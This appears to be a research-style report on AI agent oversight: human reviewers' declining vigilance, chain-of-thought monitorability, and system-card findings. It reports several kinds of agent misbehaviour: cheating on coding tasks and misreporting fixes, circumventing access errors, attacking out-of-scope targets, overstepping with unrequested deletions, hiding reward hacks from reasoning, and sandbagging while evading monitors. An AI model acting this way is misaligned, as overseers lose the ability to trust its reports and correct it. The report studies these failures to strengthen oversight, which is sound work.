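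Another mistake was even harder to see. An agent had to match measurements of a fly's leg to video frames to work out when the leg was on the ground. One of the programming languages it used numbers frames from zero, and another numbers them from one. An agent that overlooks this difference attaches every label to the wrong frame, but the program runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

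These researchers were looking for mistakes because they were testing the agents. A biologist who only wanted the flies' speed would have seen a correct number and had little reason to read further. The cases show that a good result can hide a bad method, but not that reliability made anyone complacent, because Passi and Singh did not compare how people supervised more and less reliable agents. Passi also co-wrote *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, in which some of the 17 developers interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, so the two works are not fully independent evidence of the weakness they both describe.

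### Separating reliability from experience

An experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did control which mistakes people saw. Thirty-six participants each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. On two tasks the agent's code was correct, on two it failed an automatic check, and on two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The researchers told participants that the check covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the study had results. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

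Participants' alertness seems to have worn off quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If the difference is real, a single success undid most of the effect of seeing the agent fail, and an agent with fewer visible failures would give people fewer reminders to check.

However, the second group contained only six people. Some defects were also much harder than others, with success rates from 8% to 75%, though the difference between the groups held up after the researchers adjusted for this. But across all tasks, participants did about as well on hidden defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

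These participants improved with practice, fixing 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. Anthropic's testers got worse over a session, but each was shown only one planted command, so they could not learn from missing an earlier one. Dissanayake's participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before they began the second set. Repetition may do less harm when people find out what they missed, which is also a reason to tell reviewers about planted errors afterwards.

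Familiarity with agents made no measurable difference to how many defects participants fixed, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable.

Everyone in this experiment used an agent with the same overall failure rate, so the experiment can't show what happens as an agent improves. No published study appears to have separated the effect of a coding agent's reliability from the effect of its users' experience. Anthropic's February figures track experience, its August experiment tracks the number of prompts in a session, and He et al. followed a company where everything changed at once. Dell'Acqua varied the accuracy of an AI, but the recruiters in his study were judging job applications and used it only briefly.

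An experiment could separate the effect of reliability from that of habit by randomly giving developers one of two agents, one that visibly fails on 10% of tasks and one that fails on 1%. Both groups would work on their own projects for the same number of weeks, and the researchers would plant the same hidden defects in a protected copy of each project. If reliability reduces checking, the group with the better agent should miss more of these defects. If habit is responsible, both groups should get worse at catching them at about the same rate.

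The result would affect what employers and developers should do. If habit is the main cause of careless review, removing needless prompts should help, and making the agent more reliable would not make review worse. If people relax because the agent rarely fails, they may read even a few prompts carelessly, and employers would need planted errors or some other way to keep them attentive.

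## Whether written reasoning stays informative as agents improve

As people check less of an agent's work, they leave more of the checking to other models. Typically, one frontier model reviews another's actions and the text in which the other plans them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). This text can show, for example, whether a coding agent deleted a test because it was obsolete or because the agent couldn't pass it.

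*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, among others, recommended investing in monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety methods. It also warned that monitorability might be fragile and said developers should consider how their decisions would affect it. That warning now looks well founded, because OpenAI's leading agent became better behaved in 2026 while its reasoning became harder to monitor, and Anthropic has reported some of the same changes.

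### Readable, faithful and monitorable

Reasoning text can be readable without being faithful to what led the model to act, and neither quality guarantees that it is monitorable.

Suppose a patient tells a health assistant that her rash must be an allergy, and her opinion makes the assistant more likely to agree. If the assistant makes a clear medical case for an allergy but never mentions her opinion, its written reasoning is readable but unfaithful. A monitor could not use that reasoning to tell whether her opinion influenced the answer.

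Faithful reasoning can also be useless to a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of a model that reasons faithfully in French but whose monitor doesn't understand French. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the agent, and a company can sometimes improve it by using a better monitor.

Even unfaithful reasoning may contain all the information a monitor needs. A coding agent that can't fix a bug might weaken the failing tests and write that they were out of date. The explanation is false, but it shows the monitor that the agent changed the tests, and a developer can check whether they were out of date.

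Guan and colleagues argue that faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes. That seems right for deciding whether to block an action, but it is less convincing for deciding whether to give an agent a bigger job, because the agent's real reason affects what it will do next. For example, an agent is safe to use on another project if it removes only outdated tests, but not if it weakens any test it can't pass.

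### How OpenAI tests monitorability

Researchers can score a monitor only if they know the right answer, but they can rarely observe directly what influenced a model. Guan and colleagues address this problem with three kinds of test.

In an intervention test, researchers change one thing about a task and check whether the agent's behaviour changes. For example, they might ask an agent the same multiple-choice question many times, with and without a hint that points to answer B. If the agent picks B in 20% of runs without the hint and 60% with it, the hint must account for the difference. The monitor then judges from the record of each run whether the hint influenced the answer. The researchers tell the monitor that every run included the hint, even when this is false, so the monitor has to find the evidence in the record.

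In this example, a third of the hinted runs that ended in B would have done so without the hint, and nobody can tell which ones. Intervention tests can therefore measure how well a monitor does across many runs, but they can't show whether it was right about any single run.

Process tests use problems with only a few routes to the right answer. If every correct solution to a maths problem needs one of a handful of theorems, an agent that solves it must have used one of them, and the monitor looks for evidence that it did. Guan and colleagues show one run in which the agent names the Chinese remainder theorem, and another in which it seems to use the theorem but the text is too confusing for a reader to be sure.

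In outcome-property tests, the result alone shows how the agent behaved. For example, if a coding task is impossible to complete honestly, an agent whose program passes all the tests must have cheated. In one such run, the agent described its plan in its reasoning as "arguably cheating". In another, the agent cheated without mentioning it and told the user that it had made the fix.

The score multiplies two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of runs without it that the monitor clears:

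g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 500 runs. A monitor flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 40 of the other 400. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.8 and its true negative rate (TNR) is 0.9, so its score, the product of the two, is 0.72. Flipping a coin for each run would score 0.25. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it never clears an honest run.

Accuracy would be a poor substitute for g-mean², especially with dependable agents. A monitor that never flags anything is right on about 80% of these 500 runs. If a better agent cheated in only ten of them, the same monitor would be 98% accurate. Its g-mean² is 0 in both cases, so the score doesn't rise just because the agent cheats less.

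Better behaviour still makes monitorability harder to measure, because researchers need examples of misbehaviour to test a monitor on. OpenAI does not report an outcome-property result when there are fewer than three positive cases. Guan and colleagues suggest relying more on neutral tests, such as the ones about theorems, which work no matter how well the agent behaves. They found some correlation between results on neutral tests and misbehaviour tests in the models they studied, but an agent that explains its mathematics openly may be less open about cheating.

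### What the first tests found

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) summarises results from 24 test environments. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and those that saw everything generally did best. Most of the leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, but OpenAI's models scored very low on a test of whether their reasoning revealed that they were telling users what they wanted to hear.

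Longer reasoning was generally more monitorable. OpenAI also trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of computing power. It found that a smaller model that reasons at length can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing to do this, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

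Reinforcement learning was a particular worry. It has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever earned a reward. Limits on length could teach the model to write less, and it might also learn to avoid writing thoughts that tend to precede a low reward. But if only the final answer earns the reward, training should favour reasoning that helps the model reach it. OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its largest training runs and found that it rose in the early steps and then changed little. The company cautioned that two runs were a small sample and that much larger ones might turn out differently.

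*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examined this early rise during reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Any gain in monitorability depended on the training data and did not follow from better reasoning. So a developer can't assume that a model's written reasoning becomes more informative as the model solves more problems.

### GPT-6 Astra behaves better but is harder to monitor

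The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety report OpenAI released with the model in September 2026, contains the clearest evidence so far that an agent's behaviour can improve while its reasoning becomes less informative.

OpenAI gave Astra and earlier models tasks in realistic workplace software, including email, messaging, project management and sales tools. The instructions were ambiguous, similar files were easy to confuse, and permissions were complicated, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI then counted misaligned outcomes, such as payments nobody had authorised. It ran the tests with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default, which contains instructions on when the agent should stop and ask the user for approval.

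| Misaligned outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leak of private data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

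Some types of outcome have higher rates than the overall figure, presumably because OpenAI calculated each type's rate only over the tasks where that outcome could occur.

Without the policy, Astra's overall rate was less than a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. With the policy, the rate was 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. The second comparison is closer to what users would experience, because they have the policy switched on, but the tests were deliberately difficult and don't estimate how often things go wrong in ordinary work. The policy more than halved Sol's rate but barely changed Astra's, so Astra seems to have learned most of the caution that Sol needed the policy for.

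Other tests gave similar results. When Astra hit a barrier such as a denied-access error, it looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Sol also misreported its coding work about four times as often as Astra. More honest reports directly help anyone who reads only the closing message.

Astra may behave better when it suspects a test, which raises doubts about all these results. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of its test runs, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that the model was well aligned, both because of this finding and because it had only three days for testing.

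The UK institute also found serious misbehaviour in simulated cybersecurity challenges. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In the runs AISI examined for this, Astra always discussed in its reasoning which targets were in scope, but often went on to attack the wrong ones. That reasoning would have given a monitor useful evidence. But Astra often considered that the challenge might be simulated, so it might act differently on a real network.

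OpenAI measured monitorability with Guan and colleagues' tests and a few newer ones, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Averaged across the tests, the monitor did better on Astra than on Sol when it saw only the actions and answers, but worse for most reasoning lengths when it saw only the chain of thought. With the full record, which OpenAI uses in its own monitoring of Astra, the monitor generally did worse on Astra, so the gain from the actions did not make up for the loss from the reasoning.

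### Shorter reasoning and different reasoning

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often too short to contain the evidence a monitor needed, and it was empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's. When OpenAI compared runs in which the two models wrote about the same amount, the gap narrowed at longer lengths and largely closed in three tests, including the impossible coding tasks.

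Comparing runs of equal length helps explain the decline, but it understates what an overseer loses in practice. Developers choose a reasoning setting, such as medium, rather than how many words the agent writes. At the medium setting, Astra wrote substantially less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

Astra writes less partly because it needs less written reasoning to solve a problem. AISI measured how hard a competition maths problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning. At a 50% success rate, Sol managed problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra managed problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the increase is even partly real, an agent can now solve problems without written reasoning that a recent one had to work through in writing. This makes answers faster and cheaper for users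 but leaves less reasoning for a monitor to read.

On two tests, Astra's reasoning remained less informative even when it was longer. In one, which resembles the example of the patient with the rash, OpenAI added a patient's opinion to a health question. Astra's answers shifted, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent case for the answer. The other test concerned destructive actions.

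The models also worded their reasoning differently. On impossible coding tasks with short reasoning, Astra tended to describe its workaround as routine code cleanup, while Sol more openly described getting around the constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate. But it shows that reasoning can make an action seem harmless to a monitor as well as provide useful information, which is why Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from the classifier in auto mode.

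Only some of the better results from actions alone reflect a real improvement. On the patient-opinion test and one set of science questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the added opinion or hint more often, which helps anyone reading them. On another test, Astra and Sol broke the same rule, but Astra scored higher because it did so more conspicuously. OpenAI traced two other gains to mistakes the monitor made about Sol, and one of those gains came mostly from two runs.

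People outside OpenAI may see even less, because they usually get a summary of the reasoning instead of the original text. AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing from long simulated cybersecurity runs. AISI could generally follow Astra's original reasoning, but it was more compressed than Sol's and had more phrases with no clear meaning. AISI did not test how well monitors caught Astra's misbehaviour and made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

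OpenAI released Astra anyway, because it considers good behaviour the main protection against harm and monitoring an additional one. This argument is more persuasive for released models than for models still in training. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies more on monitoring and isolation during training because it is less certain then how the model will behave. If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers lose evidence during training, when they most need it.

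Evidence of good behaviour also needs to be independent of the agent's written reasoning. The workplace tests appear to provide such evidence, since an unauthorised payment is visible whatever the agent wrote. OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding work does not, because its monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought.

### Why improvement can make reasoning less informative

OpenAI's later work suggests that Astra was not an oddity. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines how different stages of development affect two proxies for monitorability. One is how much a model can do without writing its reasoning, which AISI measured with the maths problems. The other is controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about its reasoning text, such as writing it entirely in lower case. A monitor has less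 reason to take the reasoning at face value when the model has more control over it.

Pachocki and his co-authors linked the first measure to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predicted text better, as measured by lower perplexity, could do more without written reasoning, and so could models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as companies build more intelligent ones.

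Astra's controllability rose sharply. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases. Sol did so in only 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 hardly ever did (1.7%). Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor and treated models' control over it as one way this might change. Astra's controllability increased especially during reinforcement learning, alongside the increase in what it could do without written reasoning.

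The Astra results don't contradict OpenAI's December 2025 finding that two large reinforcement-learning runs did little harm to monitoring. Those runs involved earlier models, and OpenAI measured how well monitors performed, not how well the models could control their text. But the Astra results make it unwise to expect that finding to hold for later models.

Pachocki and his co-authors acknowledge that both measures are imperfect. Inc. Russia, a business magazine that covered the study, reports that in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no harder to catch. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. The measures give an early warning that monitoring could fail, but direct tests such as Guan and colleagues' are better evidence of whether it has.

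The effect of pretraining makes a trade-off harder to avoid, because better text prediction is one of the main ways developers make models more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects evidence that improvements in perplexity consistently bring more ability to work without written reasoning. The post also cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs text through the same layers several times before producing the next word. This could let a model do more of its thinking between words. OpenAI is fairly sure that architecture did not cause Astra's increase in controllability, but it could still have caused the increase in unwritten reasoning.

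Anthropic has seen some of the same changes. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, accepted in December 2026 that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning internally without showing it in the chain of thought, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. He added that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning text when asked. Anthropic's larger models also behaved better on its automated tests. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan cautioned that models' growing awareness of being tested makes these scores harder to interpret.

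Kaplan is more optimistic than Pachocki about the consequences. He thinks developers can keep track of specific kinds of misbehaviour, such as escaping from a test environment, if they keep making their monitors more capable as the agents improve. This fits Guan and colleagues' finding that monitors do better when they have more time to reason. However, those monitors gained more from the extra time when they could read the agent's chain of thought, so better monitors may help less if agents write down less of their reasoning.

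Developers can also damage monitorability directly by rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Google examined this in a small training run that was not part of any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Signs of reward hacking (earning the reward by cheating at the task) rose by 26% over the run, but hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

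A developer who relied on the reasoning to count hacks could easily misread such a run. Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start, 888 of which were mentioned in the reasoning. If the total then rose by 26% to 1,260, about 801 would be mentioned. The developer would see about 10% fewer hacks even though the total had risen, and the number of unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459.

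This probably doesn't explain what happened with Astra, since OpenAI is fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. Careful developers can avoid that kind of pressure. The effect of better pretraining is harder to avoid, because it comes with capabilities that developers want.

### After Astra

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra's. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents. However, both were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. For example, a coding agent might say a feature was finished without mentioning that it couldn't run two of the tests. When testers instruct them to, both versions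 of Astra can sometimes evade monitors that read their reasoning, and GPT-6.2 Astra is better at it in some tests.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could argue that better behaviour offset weaker monitoring. That argument is much weaker for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose behaviour stayed about the same on most tests while monitoring became less dependable in some. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning has little value, or soon will, where it matters most. This conclusion goes further than the results support, since he also accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

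In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* predicted that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless developers acted. In its pre-release tests of models from more than one company, AISI then tracked the properties that monitoring depends on. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that by December many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

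The institute does not sell models, so it has no product to defend, and it tests them before public release. But several of the same researchers wrote both reports, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first. Properties such as controllability can also weaken some time before monitors start to miss more.

Less informative reasoning also makes ordinary mistakes harder to catch. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists such mistakes among the things overseers may need to detect. An agent that estimates a missing price may mention the estimate only in its written reasoning. If it doesn't write its reasoning down, a user has to check the price to find the error.

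### Training models to reason informatively

Developers can recover some monitorability without changing how they train a model. They can have it reason for longer, or use a smaller model that reasons for longer, and accept the extra cost. They can also question the agent after it finishes. OpenAI tried follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the reasoning the model wrote before replying. Monitors did better, especially when the original reasoning was short. They improved less when they saw only the reply, so the reasoning revealed more than the reply did. These were early results on models that predate Astra.

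Telling a model to be more open doesn't seem to make its cheating easier to catch. When OpenAI asked Astra to make its reasoning on impossible coding tasks more monitorable, the monitor caught no more of its cheating than usual.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, argue that developers should train for monitorability as they do for other qualities. Their method adds a stage after a model's main training that increases the mutual information between its chain of thought and its output. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. If C is the chain of thought, Y is the output and H is uncertainty, measured in bits, then

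I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in half its runs. Before reading the agent's reasoning, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about whether it breaks the rule in each run. If the reasoning always reveals what the agent will do, the mutual information between the reasoning and the output is 1 bit. If the reasoning lets the observer predict correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is 0.53. If the agent writes the same bland paragraph whether or not it breaks the rule, the mutual information is 0. Training that raises this number discourages the bland paragraph. The method needs only the reasoning and the output, so nobody has to label which runs were harmful.

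Anwar and colleagues tested this on three models whose reasoning had lost some of its monitorability. Training can cause this loss by, for example, compressing the reasoning or rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor. The extra stage restored most or all of the lost monitorability, and it also helped models whose reasoning was undamaged. Monitors reading the text became better at predicting unsafe behaviour, as did probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity.

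If these results carry over to models like Astra, the trend at OpenAI reflects how companies currently train their models and is not an unavoidable result of making them better. However, mutual information does not guarantee readable text, because reasoning in an unfamiliar code could predict the output as well as plain English does. Monitors' predictions improved in the experiments, which suggests that this was not a serious problem there, but it might become one if developers trained much harder for the same goal.

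The other concern is that a model might learn to satisfy one particular judge. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), which compares three ways of training for monitorability, guards against this by using one model as the judge during reinforcement learning and three different models as monitors in the tests. Its agents are small, with at most 24 billion parameters, and small models usually need written reasoning more than large ones do.

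A model that can solve half-hour maths problems without writing anything is a harder case, because training has to make it write down reasoning that it doesn't need to write down. Companies would also need to know how much speed they lose and whether the improvement survives the next round of training for better performance. OpenAI is exploring this kind of training for its own models, along with monitors that read internal activity directly. It has said it won't let monitoring decline further than a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, but its system card for Astra doesn't specify the limit.

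## Whether fewer errors make up for weaker review

Suppose an airline's agent improves from failing on 5% of its tasks to failing on 1%, while the staff who review its work catch a smaller share of its failures than before. What matters to customers is how many failures nobody catches:

undetected failures = tasks delegated × failure rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rates used here are 17% and 5%, which Anthropic recorded early and late in its testers' sessions. The rate fell as the sessions went on, not as the agent became more reliable, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

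Before the improvement, 1,000 tasks produce 50 failures, and staff miss 41.5 of them. Afterward, the same number of tasks produces 10 failures, and staff miss 9.5. Undetected failures fall by more than three quarters even though review is much worse. The airline loses this gain only if it delegates more than about 4.4 times as many tasks (41.5 ÷ 9.5).

| Failure rate | Catch rate | Undetected failures per 1,000 tasks | Growth in delegation that cancels the gain |
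|---|---|---|---|
| 5% → 1% | 17% → 5% | 41.5 → 9.5 | 4.4 times |
| 5% → 2.5% | 17% → 5% | 41.5 → 23.8 | 1.75 times |
| 5% → 1% | 90% → 45% | 5.0 → 5.5 | No gain to cancel |

If the failure rate only halves, a modest increase in delegation is enough to cancel the gain. At the software company that set out to double its engineers' output, completed work grew 3.1-fold. That much growth would more than cancel the benefit of halving the failure rate, but not of cutting it to a fifth.

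In the last row, reviewers started out catching 90% of failures, which prevented most of the harm. If their catch rate halves, even a fivefold cut in failures doesn't quite make up for it. Little is lost when reviewers who caught only 17% get worse, because they were already letting most failures through.

Better review can also reduce undetected failures as much as a better agent can. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers saw. If a checker caught 89% of all failures, the original agent would leave 5.5 undetected per 1,000 tasks, fewer than the improved agent leaves with human review. But the classifier screens for dangerous actions and wouldn't catch a refund for the wrong amount.

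### When the catch rate depends on the failure rate

Making failures rarer can cause reviewers to catch a smaller share of them. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on airport X-ray screening, describes studies in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people decided sooner that there was nothing to find and looked at fewer objects in each image.

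A reviewer may also choose to check less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how much checking minimises the total time spent on checking, repairs and the consequences of missed errors. Let κ be the average time needed to find an existing error, R the time needed to repair it, and c the time somebody later loses if it is missed. Finding an error therefore saves c − R minutes.

The longer the reviewer looks without success, the less likely it is that the draft contains an error. If u is the chance that it contains one the reviewer has not yet found, another minute of checking finds it with probability u/κ and saves u(c − R)/κ minutes on average. Checking stops being worthwhile when that saving falls to one minute, which happens when

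u = κ / (c − R)

This result doesn't depend on the agent's error rate. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if missed, so the reviewer stops when the chance of an undetected error is 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The table applies those values to agents of different quality.

| Agent's error rate | Checking time per task | Catch rate | Undetected errors per 1,000 tasks |
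|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2.5% | 5.4 minutes | 66% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5.0 |

In this model, a better agent saves the reviewer time but doesn't lower the rate of undetected errors until it is good enough that checking is no longer worthwhile. Until then, delegating more work increases the total number of undetected errors. The reviewer isn't being careless, provided that c includes the harm a missed error does to everyone, not just to the reviewer. The rate stays constant only under certain assumptions about how quickly people find errors, and it didn't stay constant when Lijo tried others.

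Reviewers who overrate the agent miss more errors. If they believe it errs a tenth as often as it does, but still check a little, they miss ten times as many errors as they should. Lijo tested a version of this with an AI reviewer checking figures in company briefs. When it knew the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. This is weak evidence about people, because the reviewer was an AI that had been given explicit costs. But Qi and Wang also found, in their model of human workers, that the harm comes from overrating the AI.

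An employer can't determine how much review an agent needs from its accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

### Costs that a count of failures misses

Undetected failures don't all cost the same. If each of the 41.5 undetected failures is a wrong refund of $210, the airline loses $8,715. With the improved agent's 9.5, it loses $1,995. But the airline may respond to the improvement by letting the agent handle group bookings, where mistakes are more expensive. If the average undetected failure then costs more than about $917, the airline loses more than it did before, even with the same number of tasks. If the airline also doubles the number of tasks, that threshold falls to about $459.

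Averages are even less useful for assessing the risk of rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues' harm score gives a high-severity violation only four times the weight of a low-severity one. That may be reasonable for comparing customer service agents, but someone deciding whether to let an agent delete databases needs to know about the worst cases.

The formula also gives only an average, and failures may come all at once. If an agent issues 1,000 refunds a day, a 1% failure rate could mean ten wrong refunds every day, or 99 days with no errors and then one day when a software update makes all 1,000 refunds wrong. Staff could correct ten errors a day but might be overwhelmed by 1,000.

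Reviewers can also miss the same failures. Two reviewers who each catch half of an agent's failures together catch three quarters if their misses are unrelated, but only half if they miss the same ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that people who combine AI-generated research results without allowing for shared errors will reach wrong conclusions.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to measure how often AI reviewers catch the same ones. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but all the systems together caught 93, so using several reviewers helps a lot. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. He didn't count false alarms, and a group of reviewers would probably raise more of them than any one reviewer.

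The errors that remain after an agent improves may be the ones that are hard to catch. Suppose an agent makes 30 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones in 1,000 tasks, and reviewers catch half of the obvious errors and a tenth of the subtle ones. They catch 17 of the 50, or 34%. If developers then eliminate every obvious error, reviewers catch two of the remaining 20, or 10%. Undetected errors fall from 33 to 18, but the catch rate also falls by more than two thirds. An employer might wrongly blame the reviewers, who are as careful as before.

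Two experiments support the idea that reviewers miss less obvious errors more often. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 55% of ratings that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who missed hidden defects in an agent's code had often run generic checks that couldn't have revealed them, and some had misread evidence of the defects.

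Training may make this worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that agents trained on human judgements learn to produce work that looks correct to human judges. The remaining errors are then likely to be ones that human reviewers miss. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve confident summaries, developers treat those approvals as evidence of success, and the next agent writes summaries that are even easier to approve.

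Finally, the catch rate can fall sharply when an automated checker stops working. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much checking practice to give its staff. With the best checker in the model, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors but gives staff no routine practice, so they catch only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a less informative checker, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors, and staff catch 75.0% when the checker first fails.

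Even if the staff never recover their skill, the better checker still leaves fewer undetected errors on average, as long as it is out of action less than about 19% of the time. In the model, the staff recover much of their skill, and the gap shrinks to six percentage points within ten periods. The danger is that errors and outages may coincide, for example if the same software update breaks both the agent and its checker.

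### Honest mistakes and wrong aims

An agent that misreads a booking and refunds the wrong amount has made an honest mistake. Better models, clearer tools and more testing can make such mistakes rarer. But an agent can also do the wrong thing competently. Suppose the airline rewards its agent for clearing the refund queue, and the agent learns to approve doubtful claims. It fills in every form correctly and works around any tool that fails. Making it more consistent and robust would only help it approve more doubtful claims.

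Coding agents already do a mild version of this. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu (2026) found that agents given harmless requests sometimes did more than the user had asked, such as deleting unrelated files or rewriting settings. Qu treats this as a problem of authorisation, separate from ability. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios when Qu removed that statement.

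An agent could therefore get a perfect score on a test that spells out the agent's limits and still overstep in ordinary use, where people rarely list everything that is off limits. Better tests would fix part of the problem. But a test can catch only the kinds of overstepping its designers thought of, so oversight has to continue after an agent passes.

The average catch rate may not apply to an agent with the wrong aim either. Honest mistakes occur regardless of who is watching, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing to avoid detection. A company that catches 90% of honest mistakes might catch far fewer of the failures an agent tries to hide.

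Some misdirected behaviour is easy to recognise from actions alone. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to attack a planted target outside its assignment, a monitor with the full record caught every successful attack. Deliberately poor work is much harder to recognise because it looks like an honest mistake.

OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which saw the full record, caught almost none for either model.

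Astra was following instructions, so the test doesn't show how often it would do this on its own. But a reliability benchmark would record these answers as ordinary errors, and developers might conclude that the model was less capable than it is. Reading its written reasoning is one of the few ways they could discover the mistake.

### How weaker monitoring distorts measurements of reliability

An airline that counts only the failures its staff catch can mistake worse review for a better agent. If the agent fails on 5% of tasks and staff catch 17% of those failures, they record 8.5 failures per 1,000 tasks. If the agent stays the same but the catch rate falls to 5%, they record 2.5, and the agent appears more than three times as reliable.

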